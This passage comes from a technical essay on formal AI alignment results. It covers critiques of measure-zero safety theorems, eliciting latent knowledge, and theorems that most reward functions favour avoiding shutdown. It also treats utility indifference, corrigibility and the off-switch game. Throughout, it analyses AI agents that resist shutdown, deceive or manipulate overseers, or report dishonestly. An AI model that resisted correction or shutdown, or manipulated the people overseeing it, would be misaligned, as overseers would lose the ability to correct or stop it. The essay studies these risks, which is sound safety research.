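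Yet Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed distribution over inputs, enough correct training data can make the probability of error as small as desired. Their proof uses a program that memorises answers to short prompts, which may require an enormous amount of data. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny total probability. If the $i$-th prompt has probability $1/2^i$, the prompts after the twentieth have a combined probability of about one in a million. If prompts have a maximum length, only finitely many can produce errors.

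### Yao's theorem on safe networks

So far a tolerance has always turned a thin set into a thick one. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that for safety it does not. His theorem concerns ReLU networks and holds that the "robustly $\epsilon$-safe" ones have measure zero in parameter space. The proof, in Appendix A.3 of his paper, has four steps:

1. Suppose the safe set has positive measure. By Lebesgue's density theorem it has a density point $w_0$, where the safe share of a surrounding ball tends to 1 as the ball shrinks.
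2. Let the margin $M(w)$ be the smallest distance from any input in the region $X$ to the network's decision boundary, where its classification changes. A network counts as safe if $M(w) \ge \epsilon$, so $M(w_0) \ge \epsilon$.
3. The margin is a continuous function of the weights, and its gradient at $w_0$ is generically nonzero. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the margin.
4. If $M(w_0) = \epsilon$, the step makes the network unsafe. If $M(w_0) > \epsilon$, a suitable step still takes the margin below $\epsilon$. Every ball around $w_0$ therefore contains an unsafe network, which contradicts the choice of $w_0$ as a density point.

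Step 1 is correct. Step 4 fails for any network whose margin exceeds $\epsilon$, because the change needed to make that network unsafe may not be small. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$, the margin at $w_0$ is 0.3, and the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Any unsafe network is then more than 0.2 away from $w_0$, so the ball of radius 0.1 around $w_0$ contains only safe networks. The continuity asserted in step 3 guarantees a ball of safe networks, of some radius, around every network with a margin above $\epsilon$. A ball has positive volume, so the theorem is false if even one such network exists.

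The last inference in step 4 is also invalid. At a density point, the share of nearby networks that are safe must tend to 1, but some of them can still be unsafe. For example, the set left after removing the small intervals around the rationals fills 99 per cent of the unit interval, even though every interval contains points outside it. Yao's argument would at most show that the safe set has no interior.

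A network with four weights gives a counterexample. Let $g(x) = a\max(0, bx+c) + d$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, and let the output be catastrophic when $g(x) \ge 0$. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ lie strictly between $-0.4$ and $0.4$, and $d$ lies strictly between $-1.4$ and $-0.6$. For any $x$ between $-2.75$ and $2.75$, the ReLU term is then below $0.4 \times (0.4 \times 2.75 + 0.4) = 0.6$, so $g(x)$ is negative. Any decision boundary is therefore at least 1.75 away from every input. These networks fill a cube of volume $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ in weight space, and all of them are safe for any $\epsilon$ up to 1.75.

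Every network in the cube is useless because it classifies all its inputs the same way. This points to a flaw in the definition of the margin. If the input region is connected and a network classifies some inputs one way and some the other, the decision boundary crosses the region and $M(w)=0$. When a task requires both classifications, the safe set is therefore empty for any positive $\epsilon$, and the theorem is true only because the definition excludes every network that could do the task. The margin also ignores which side of the boundary the inputs are on, so a network that is catastrophic on every input can have a large margin.

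Elsewhere in the paper, Yao defines robust safety as never producing a catastrophic output at or near any input. A network can meet this definition and still be useful, because its boundaries can separate one safe answer from another. If the input region is closed and bounded, the networks that score the catastrophic output strictly below the best safe one at every input form an open set, which has positive volume unless it is empty.

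The argument in Appendix B.7 is meant to extend the result to any tolerance $\epsilon$ on the average rate of harm, but it gets a set inclusion backwards. It uses a smaller tolerance $\delta$, for which the safe set supposedly has measure zero, and treats the safe set for $\epsilon$ as a subset of that set. In fact, the set for $\epsilon$ contains the set for $\delta$, because every policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. The set for $\epsilon$ could therefore have positive measure even if the set for $\delta$ has measure zero.

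Yao's own experiment shows the difference. He drew 50,000 linear policies at random, and 0.372 per cent of them, or 186, had a hazard probability below 0.01. A set of measure zero would have contained none. His caption presents the figure as support for the theorem, but it shows that policies safe to within 1 per cent are uncommon in his sample, at about one in 269. (His further claim, that training paths almost surely miss the safe set, starts by assuming that the set is even thinner than measure zero requires.)

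If a definition of alignment tolerates some error, it can be possible to prove that an aligned policy exists. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, call an agent aligned if its actions always maximise expected future social welfare. They relax this to "probably approximately aligned", which means that from any given state, the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum with at least a chosen probability. They prove that a computable policy of this kind exists if the agent's model of the world is accurate enough.

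The accuracy condition is severe. With a discount rate of 0.9 and an $\varepsilon$ of one tenth of the possible range of welfare, the model's error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero for a perfect model), must stay below about $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ for every state and action. The theorem also does not establish how common such policies are.

### Counting safe functions

Yao makes a separate argument by counting functions instead of measuring weights. There are $2^{2^m}$ functions that take $m$ bits and return one bit. If exactly one of them is safe, the safe share is $2^{-2^m}$, which for ten bits is about 1 in $10^{308}$. But the paper is inconsistent about $m$. Its definition of expressiveness refers to $m$ inputs, which allow only $2^m$ functions, so with ten inputs the safe share would be 1 in 1,024.

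The assumption that only one function is safe matters more. It means that safety fixes the output on every input. If safety instead fixes the output on only $s$ inputs and allows any output on the rest, the number of safe functions is $2^{2^m - s}$ and their share is $2^{-s}$, whatever $m$ is. With three fixed outputs, one function in eight is safe, and with twenty, about one in a million is.

Safe functions can be extremely rare by this count if $s$ grows with the number of inputs. With twenty bits there are about a million inputs, and fixing the output on 1 per cent of them leaves a share of about $2^{-10{,}486}$. But competent functions are at least as rare. Only one function of twenty bits correctly reports whether the first of two ten-bit numbers is larger, yet a single unit with suitable weights can compute it. A uniform count of functions is therefore a poor guide to what training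 will find.

### Whether training data single out honest reporting

A thick set of honest models is little help if dishonest models fit the training data equally well. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this could happen. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and one part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases simple enough for people to judge.

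At least two kinds of reporter could result. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal representation into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, so they have identical training loss. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the developers most need an honest answer.

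Mistakes in the labels break this tie in favor of the simulator. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels are human errors that the simulator reproduces, and each reporter gives its own yes-or-no answer a probability of 0.99. With the loss $-\ln p$, those ten labels add about 46 to the translator's total loss and about 0.1 to the simulator's.

Behavioural tests may not expose the simulator either. If developers infer the reporter's beliefs from its answers to neutral questions, as the MASK benchmark does, a simulator can pass as honest because it gives the human's view every time. To show that it is dishonest, developers have to compare its answers with the predictor's internal state.

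Christiano and colleagues considered several changes to training that might favour the translator, and found a possible counterexample to each. One was to penalise reporters that would work with many predictors, since a simulator needs only the predicted video and a translator needs the details of one predictor. A bad reporter could avoid this penalty by memorising its predictor and answering nonsensically with any other. Another was to penalise inconsistent answers across cases, but a reporter could learn to look consistent. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding more variable answers, but a reporter could earn that reward by picking at random among the situations a human would consider possible.

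These counterexamples show that each method could fail, not that it usually would. The 2021 report calls it plausible that translating is the most natural way to answer, because the predictor already models the scene. Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 per cent that a solution exists for the worst case.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The paper distinguishes honesty, which concerns the agent's own model of the world, from truthfulness, which concerns the world itself. The proof covers any strategy that does not favour some agents over others when all of them perform optimally under every change to the environment, because some of these agents simulate the evaluation instead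 of reporting their beliefs.

Friedl and colleagues show that a dishonest outcome is possible, so honesty is not certain, but dishonesty could occur in nearly every run or hardly ever. Among the functions that fit the data, gradient descent tends to find simpler ones, which helps honesty if translating is simpler than simulating a person. The evidence on whether networks copy their supervisors' mistakes is mixed. In experiments where weaker models supervised stronger ones, the stronger models avoided some of the errors in their labels but reproduced others.

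*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a possible remedy on a small scale. A seven-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, an amount that represented the evaluator's suggestibility. If those amounts were uniformly distributed, honesty and flattery earned the same reward on average.

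Ordinary training on this reward left the rate of false agreement almost unchanged, at 47.9 per cent. Harris and colleagues then added a label to each training prompt stating how suggestible the evaluator was, and tested the model with a label of zero, which it had never seen in training. The average rate of false agreement fell to 21.6 per cent. Six of the nine runs, which differed only in their random seed, learned to follow the label, while the other three remained as sycophantic as the original model. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent. The task is also far easier to check than one involving a tampered camera. Even so, the same training produced both results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that honest behaviour is either generic or measure-zero among its outcomes.

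## How many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown

In the two-state example, complying and continuing each led to a single outcome, and half of the reward functions drawn from bell curves centred on zero favoured complying. An agent that stays on usually has several outcomes to choose from, and staying on is the better choice if even one of them is better than being off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about how much these extra options reduce the share of reward functions that favour shutdown.

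### One way to be off, three ways to stay on

Suppose the program has four actions in the Asked state. Comply takes it to Off, and the other three take it to Lab, Office and Depot. All four destinations are *terminal states*, meaning the program stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step. Whatever the discount rate, the optimal policy goes to the destination with the highest reward.

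There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four destinations. Off gets the 4 in six of them, because the other three rewards can be assigned to the other destinations in six ways. Complying is therefore optimal for a quarter of the 24 reward functions.

Swapping rewards gives the same answer, and this method generalises. If we swap the rewards of Off and Lab in any of the six reward functions that favour complying, Lab becomes the best destination. Swapping Off with Office or Depot works the same way, so the six reward functions produce 18 others, all different, that favour staying on.

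Complying is the only optimal action when Off's reward exceeds each of the other three. Because these inequalities are strict, the reward functions that satisfy them form an open set with positive volume, so they do not have measure zero. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the program accepts shutdown with probability one quarter. If that distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, Off's reward, when it is the highest, exceeds the next highest by 0.2 on average.

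With $n$ alternatives to Off, the share of reward functions that favour Off is $1/(n+1)$, which is 10 per cent for nine alternatives, 1 per cent for 99 and one in a million for 999,999. When Off is best, its average lead also shrinks as alternatives are added, to about 0.01 with 99. Both the share and the lead stay positive for any finite number of alternatives.

### The orbit theorem

A *permutation* reassigns rewards among states. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it, so the 24 assignments above form one orbit.

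In a larger environment, an agent passes through many states on its way to any destination. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its *visit distribution*, which lists the discounted number of visits it makes to each state. The policy's expected return is the sum, over all states, of each state's reward times its discounted number of visits. Shutting down for good allows only one visit distribution, while staying on usually allows many.

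The theorem requires a symmetry in the environment, in which the options after staying on *contain a copy* of the options after shutdown. That is, some set of pairwise swaps of states must turn every visit distribution available after shutdown into one available after staying on. The agent must also have no third way of reaching the states involved.

Let $V_{\text{off}}(R)$ and $V_{\text{on}}(R)$ be the best returns available after shutting down and after staying on, under the reward function $R$. Suppose $R$ favours shutdown, and let $R'$ be the reward function that results from making the swaps. Then

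$$V_{\text{off}}(R') \le V_{\text{on}}(R) < V_{\text{off}}(R) \le V_{\text{on}}(R').$$

The middle inequality restates the supposition. The right-hand inequality holds because the swaps move the rewards along with the states, so any return available from shutdown under $R$ is available after staying on under $R'$. Making the swaps twice restores $R$, so the same argument with $R$ and $R'$ exchanged gives the left-hand inequality. Therefore $R'$ favours staying on. Since different reward functions have different swapped versions, every orbit contains at least as many members that favour staying on as members that favour shutdown.

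In the theorem, "most" refers to a count within each orbit that gives every reward function equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some of these functions than others.

The theorem also applies to probability distributions over reward functions, and an example shows the limits of "most". Suppose a developer reliably gives Off a reward between 3 and 4 and every other destination a reward between 0 and 1. Every reward function the developer might choose then favours complying, so the developer's program complies every time. The theorem still holds, because the orbit of this distribution has four members, one for each destination that could have received the high reward, and three of the four favour staying on.

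Exact copies are hard to find in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues have a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so that only long-run outcomes matter. Most members of each orbit favour ending up somewhere other than any one given terminal state, provided the agent could stay in some other state. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach.

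Short-sighted agents gain less from keeping options open. Suppose Lab, Office and Depot lie behind a hallway. An agent with a discount rate of zero compares Off only with the hallway, so complying with shutdown is optimal for half of the orderings. As the discount rate approaches 1, the share falls to a quarter.

### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the optimality requirement with *retargetability*. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if some permutation turns every setting that makes shutdown more likely than staying on into one that makes staying on more likely. If $n$ such permutations never produce the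 same setting twice, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many settings favour staying on as favour shutdown.

Suppose the program uses the softmax function to turn the four destinations' rewards into choice probabilities. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, it picks the best destination only 64 per cent of the time. But complying is more likely than staying on only when Off has the reward of 4, so the count is still 6 out of 24. The theorem does not apply to a program that shuts down regardless of its rewards, because such a program is not retargetable.

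The new assumption is that moving a reward from one outcome to another moves the agent's behaviour with it. This can fail when training is weak. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, does not learn to leave the first room, whatever weights the reward gives the items. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms stays for the key in the first room if the key is worth more, and leaves if a sword in another room is worth more, so swapping the two weights changes where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and their warning about real-world agents depends on this.

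### Goals that fit the training data

Training rules out many reward functions, because an agent pursuing them would have performed badly. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the count still holds for the reward functions that remain. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, a game whose training levels always have the coin at the far end, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. Agents trained on these levels can run to the end and ignore a coin placed elsewhere.

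Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it never visited in training, from which it can reach only other unvisited states. One of its actions shuts it down. The training data don't constrain the rewards of unvisited states, so a reward function that is compatible with training stays compatible when those rewards are permuted.

The swap argument now applies to any state that the agent can keep revisiting. In this model, an agent that shuts down collects the shutdown reward once, while an agent that stays on can collect a revisited state's reward many times. Suppose the discounted number of visits to such a state is $v > 1$. If shutdown is optimal, the shutdown reward must be at least $v$ times the other state's reward, so swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worse than revisiting. With $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

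The number of states that qualify depends on the discount rate. At a discount rate of 0.9, a state the agent can stay in qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. At 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

Krakovna and Kramar's simplifying assumptions include a finite environment, a high discount rate and rewards that are never negative. If negative rewards were allowed, a reward of $-1$ in every state would make shutdown optimal, because shutdown ends the losses. The most important assumption is that the agent learns a goal and that training draws this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set.

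### Whether learned goals resemble permuted ones

Permuting a goal may produce one that the agent could not easily have had. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at $-100$. Swapping the numbers yields a robber, but this does not show that the person came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more permutations that favour crime without making crime more likely.

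In his paper on the shutdown problem, Thorstad argues similarly against treating a trained model's goal as a random draw from the goals compatible with its training. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one, because it has learned about theft in general. Training therefore constrains the rewards the model assigns to new states.

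Even a moderate bias from training can outweigh the number of options. Suppose all rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and training then adds a bonus $b$ to the reward for Off. With $n$ alternatives, the probability that complying is optimal is

$$b + \frac{1-b^{\,n+1}}{n+1}.$$

| Alternatives to Off | No bonus | Bonus of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 72% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 35% |
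| 99 | 1% | 26% |

Without the bonus, the share of reward functions that favour Off approaches zero as the number of alternatives grows, but with the bonus it never falls below 25 per cent. If training instead lowers the reward for Off by 0.25, the share with three alternatives drops from 25 to 8 per cent, and with 99 alternatives it is practically zero. An agent trained mainly to finish tasks might well acquire such a bias against Off.

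Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They grant that designers try to specify good reward functions, but they suspect that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to find. CoinRun partly supports them, because it shows that a learned goal can fit all the training data and still be wrong. But it does not show that such errors are spread evenly over permutations, which the counting argument assumes.

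Thorstad's second example, which concerns how to count states, replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has nine end states and there are three outside it, nine of the twelve possible top-ranked states are in Dreamland, so 75 per cent of orderings favour entering it. Thorstad infers that either designers have an easy fix, which is to offer agents a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

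The second possibility is more plausible. Reward functions that value all nine dreams equally have measure zero among reward functions on twelve states, but we would expect an agent that cares about the outside world to have one. A goal can therefore be typical of agents even if it has measure zero in the space of reward functions used in the theorems.

### Rewards for actions and features

The orbit theorem assumes that each state has its own reward, and rewards of another form can have different symmetries. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with five possible actions. Suppose that four of them lead to death and the player survives only by climbing down a ladder. If the reward depends on the player's immediate action, most permutations of the reward therefore favour dying, but if it depends on where the player ends up, most favour surviving. Turner and Tadepalli say their results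 are less worrying for systems that developers can retarget only over actions, but that such systems are also less useful.

Rewards based on a few features can merge options that the theorem counts separately. If the reward depends only on whether the program is running, Lab, Office and Depot count as one option. A positive weight on running favours staying on and a negative weight favours accepting shutdown, so if both signs are equally likely, the share of reward functions that favour accepting shutdown is back to a half.

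Sparse rewards, which are nonzero in only a few states, cause a different problem because an agent cannot learn from a reward it never finds. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of moving a reward from the first state of the game to the last. Most algorithms of the time would never have reached the last state, so they would not have learned to go there. Better exploration would remove this obstacle. Sparsity makes no difference to an optimal agent. If one of the four destinations has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the reward still favours complying in one case out of four.

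### From avoiding shutdown to seeking power

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average return an optimal agent could get from it across a range of reward functions, rescaled and excluding the reward for the state itself. With uniformly distributed rewards and a discount rate close to 1, the shutdown state, Off, has a power of 1/2, and the hallway to three end states has a power of 3/4. Optimal agents do not always seek power in this sense. In one example, an action leads to more power than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

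"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also conjectures that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that the theorems do not establish this. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not easily stop a dangerous system, but it does not show that the system is dangerous. An agent may also find something useful without pursuing it by every available means, just as most people want money but would not rob a bank. Power in the theorems' sense is equally useful to an agent with a harmless goal, such as saving the whales.

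This objection does more to weaken the argument for catastrophe than to change the count of reward functions that favour accepting shutdown. An agent that resists a legitimate shutdown request fails to be corrigible, however modest its other aims are.

Other philosophers have tested the idea without using Markov decision processes. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly selected desires and, according to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), found biases towards keeping options open, preserving current desires and leaving less to chance. But according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow gives no better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own survival. The orbit count also gives even odds if survival leads to only one outcome, since it favours survival only because survival allows later choices. Nathaniel Sharadin is sceptical of such arguments more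 generally.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that they will. He allows any utility function over final outcomes and, to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, treats every permutation of the utilities as equally likely. Under these assumptions, power is useful for most goals. But many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants, so the result often can't be used to predict which option it will choose. Tarsney expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an option that gives access to almost every outcome is attractive whatever the agent's goal is.

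Turner's view of the work has changed. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would lead a highly intelligent AI to take over the world. He has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading, and now stresses that reward shapes a network during training without necessarily becoming its goal. He still thinks retargetability is informative about agents that choose actions by their outcomes. In a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he finds no good evidence that future language models would become an existential threat without a prompt to pursue a large-scale task. He still worries about people building agents out of these models and instructing them to carry out large projects. Such agents come closer to choosing by outcomes, which the retargetability theorem requires.

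## Corrigibility as a tie, a strict preference or a gap in preferences

The counting theorems concern goals that nobody designed with shutdown in mind. A developer can instead try to build an agent whose preferences give it no reason to interfere with the off switch. Small errors affect three such designs very differently. In the first, the agent values shutting down and continuing to run exactly equally. In the second, it strictly prefers to let people decide. In the third, it has no preference between the two outcomes but doesn't value them equally either, as a person may be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine.

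### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. An AI that plans to turn against its overseers has a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong proposed removing that reason by making the AI indifferent to the explosion while leaving its other goals unchanged.

His method corrects the AI's utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events. Suppose that, from some point on, those that end in the AI's destruction have an average utility of 2 and the others average 10. The corrected function adds 8 to the utility of each course of events that ends in destruction. Both averages are then 10, so changing the probability of destruction no longer changes the AI's expected utility.

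Soares and colleagues replaced the explosives with a shutdown button and worked out what happens when the two values don't match. Let $v$ be the value of carrying on, $s$ the value of shutting down, and $q$ the probability that the programmers press the button if the agent leaves them alone. Suppose the agent can lower this probability by $\delta$, for instance by deceiving the programmers, at a cost $\chi$ to its work. Interfering then changes its expected utility by

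$$\delta(v-s) - \chi(1-q+\delta).$$

If $s$ is too low, this is positive and the agent interferes. If $s$ is too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do something harmful just to make the programmers press it.

Suppose $v=10$, $q=0.5$, $\delta=0.4$ in either direction, and the agent loses $\chi=0.1$ by interfering. It then leaves the button alone only if $s$ lies between 9.775 and 10.025. If $\chi$ is a tenth as large, the range shrinks to between 9.9775 and 10.0025, and if $\chi$ is zero, only $s=10$ works. The width of the safe range is therefore proportional to $\chi$. An agent that becomes better at manipulating people would presumably lose less by doing it, so an error in $s$ that is harmless in a weak agent could be dangerous in a stronger one.

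The developer also has to maintain the tie. If an indifferent agent wins a lottery, it can do more by carrying on, so $v$ rises and $s$ has to rise with it. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction that the agent recomputes from its own expectations. The developer doesn't need to know $v$, and the tie holds by construction if the agent's calculations are exact, but in a trained network they probably wouldn't be. If the network's planning and its correction used estimates of $v$ that differed by 0.05, the agent that gives up less by interfering would act on the difference.

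Even an exact tie fails some of the conditions for corrigibility. Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, their corrected agent behaves exactly like an agent that assumes nobody will. If the corrected agent were writing software to control heavy machinery, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command, because it assigns no value to that ability.

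The agent also has a reason to arrange for shutdown after bad news. Suppose the original utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button after tails, heads is certain given that the button stays unpressed, so the agent values this plan at 10.

Armstrong thought that an indifferent AI would probably stay indifferent as it improved itself, but he warned that this was not automatic. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) introduced a procedure that makes nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance. The procedure elicits the agent's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates to its goal without penalty. If such a procedure works, the developer can deliberately construct a goal that lies in the thin set.

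### Turner's correction environment

Alexander Turner's *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (2021) examines which reward functions make an agent accept a new policy. ("VNM" refers to von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms describe agents that maximise expected utility.) In its example, an agent can occupy three locations, A, B and C. It starts at B and acts for ten steps, and its reward depends only on its final state. People will correct the agent, making it follow a policy that ends at A, unless it immediately disables the correction mechanism. If it does, it can go anywhere.

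Turner calls an agent *weakly corrigible* to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies allows the correction, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do.

Suppose first that the reward can depend on whether the agent disabled the mechanism. There are four possible outcomes: A after correction, and A, B or C after disabling. The agent is strictly corrigible if A after correction has the highest reward of the four. This is true of at most a quarter of the permutations of any reward function, by the swapping argument behind the orbit theorems.

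If the reward depends only on location, disabling the mechanism and walking to A is exactly as good as accepting the correction, so strict corrigibility is impossible. The agent is weakly corrigible if no location has a higher reward than A, which holds for a third of the orderings of three different rewards. With $n$ locations, the two fractions become $1/(n+1)$ and $1/n$.

An agent that accepts correction to A under such a reward already rated A at least as highly as anything else, so the correction achieves little. Developers want to be able to redirect the agent to any location. Let $R$ be the reward for each location. Weak corrigibility to A requires $R(A) \ge R(B)$ and $R(A) \ge R(C)$, and the corrections to B and C require the corresponding inequalities. Together they force

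$$R(A) = R(B) = R(C).$$

The constant reward functions form a line in the three-dimensional space of reward functions, so they have codimension two and measure zero. An agent with a constant reward also has no reason to do anything useful.

Tolerating small losses makes corrigibility only a little more likely. Suppose the agent accepts any correction that lowers its reward by at most 0.01, and the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that all three rewards lie within 0.01 of one another is about 0.03 per cent. With ten locations, it is about one in $10^{17}$.

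If the reward can depend on the mechanism, strict corrigibility to all three corrections becomes possible. Every outcome after correction must get a higher reward than every outcome after disabling, which is true of one in 20 orderings of the six rewards. These reward functions form an open set, but under them the agent can gain by manipulating people into correcting it when they were not planning to.

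A commenter on Turner's post suggested giving the lowest rewards to outcomes in which the agent has disabled the mechanism, and adding a correction like Armstrong's so that being corrected is exactly as good as being left alone. The agent then strictly prefers not to disable the mechanism, and small errors would not change this preference. But it is only indifferent to manipulating people, and Turner replied that manipulation was therefore still among its optimal choices. A small error in the correction would turn that indifference into an incentive.

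Turner's impossibility result also depends on rewarding only the final state. A reward on whole histories can equal the value of the final location if the agent never disabled the mechanism, and zero if it did. If every location has a value of at least 1, accepting correction always beats disabling the mechanism, and errors of less than 0.5 in each value can't reverse this. Turner called the solution "hacky" because it rules out an action the designer has already identified as bad, and he noted that manipulation could still be optimal. Another commenter thought the proof showed that such prohibitions might be necessary. On this view, corrigibility concerns the methods an agent uses, so a ranking of final states can't express it.

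In a note added in 2023, TurnTrout wrote that the result has limited relevance because the post equates an agent's goal with its reward function, a view he no longer holds. The algebra still applies to an agent that plans with an explicit utility function over final states, but it gives no estimate of how often training produces such an agent.

### Deferring to a better judge

The agents in these examples know what they want. Researchers have also studied *cooperative* agents, which want whatever a person wants but are unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, introduced the standard model. In this model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to a human, $U$. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human choose between allowing the action and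 switching the robot off.

A human who knows $U$ and judges perfectly allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth the average of $\max(U, 0)$. This is at least as much as acting or switching off is worth, and strictly more whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth $+10$ with probability 0.6 and $-10$ with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. Waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, since the human blocks the action when it is bad. The robot prefers to wait by a margin of 4, so it would still defer if these numbers were moderately wrong, or if taking up the human's time reduced the value of waiting by less than 4.

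It also survives some human error. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e,$$

which exceeds 2 as long as $e$ is below 0.4. More generally, if the action is good with probability $q$, and $q$ is at least one half, waiting beats acting when $e < 1-q$. The robot defers if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be by going ahead. When $q$ is below one half, the alternative is switching off, and waiting wins if $e < q$. The pairs $(q, e)$ that favour deference form an open triangle covering a quarter of the unit square.

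When the robot is certain ($q=1$), waiting for a perfect judge and acting are both worth 10, so the two options tie, and any chance of human error makes acting strictly better. A robot that learns about the human's wishes may approach certainty on its own. If the human errs 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 3.5 more than acting at $q=0.6$ but only 0.5 more at $q=0.9$, and at $q=0.97$ acting is worth 0.2 more.

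*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a robot that learns from the human's stated preferences. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable the switch.

The model of human error matters too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that chance picks the action's value and only the human learns it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that it unrealistically assumes an irrational human always picks the worse option. They add that people can also seem to err when they cannot rank their options. Companies often train models on people's choices between pairs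 of answers, with no option to call two answers incomparable. Someone who cannot rank the answers may choose differently on different days, which makes her look less rational to the system than she is.

The agent's uncertainty must also cover the mistake that people want to correct. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction and is unsure only about what produces it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The equivalent in the off-switch game is a robot that is wrongly certain its action is good.

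### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

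| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth $-1$ on average, so the human switches the assistant off. On version 2.0, it is worth $+2$ on average, so the human lets the code run. The average payoff across both versions is 1.

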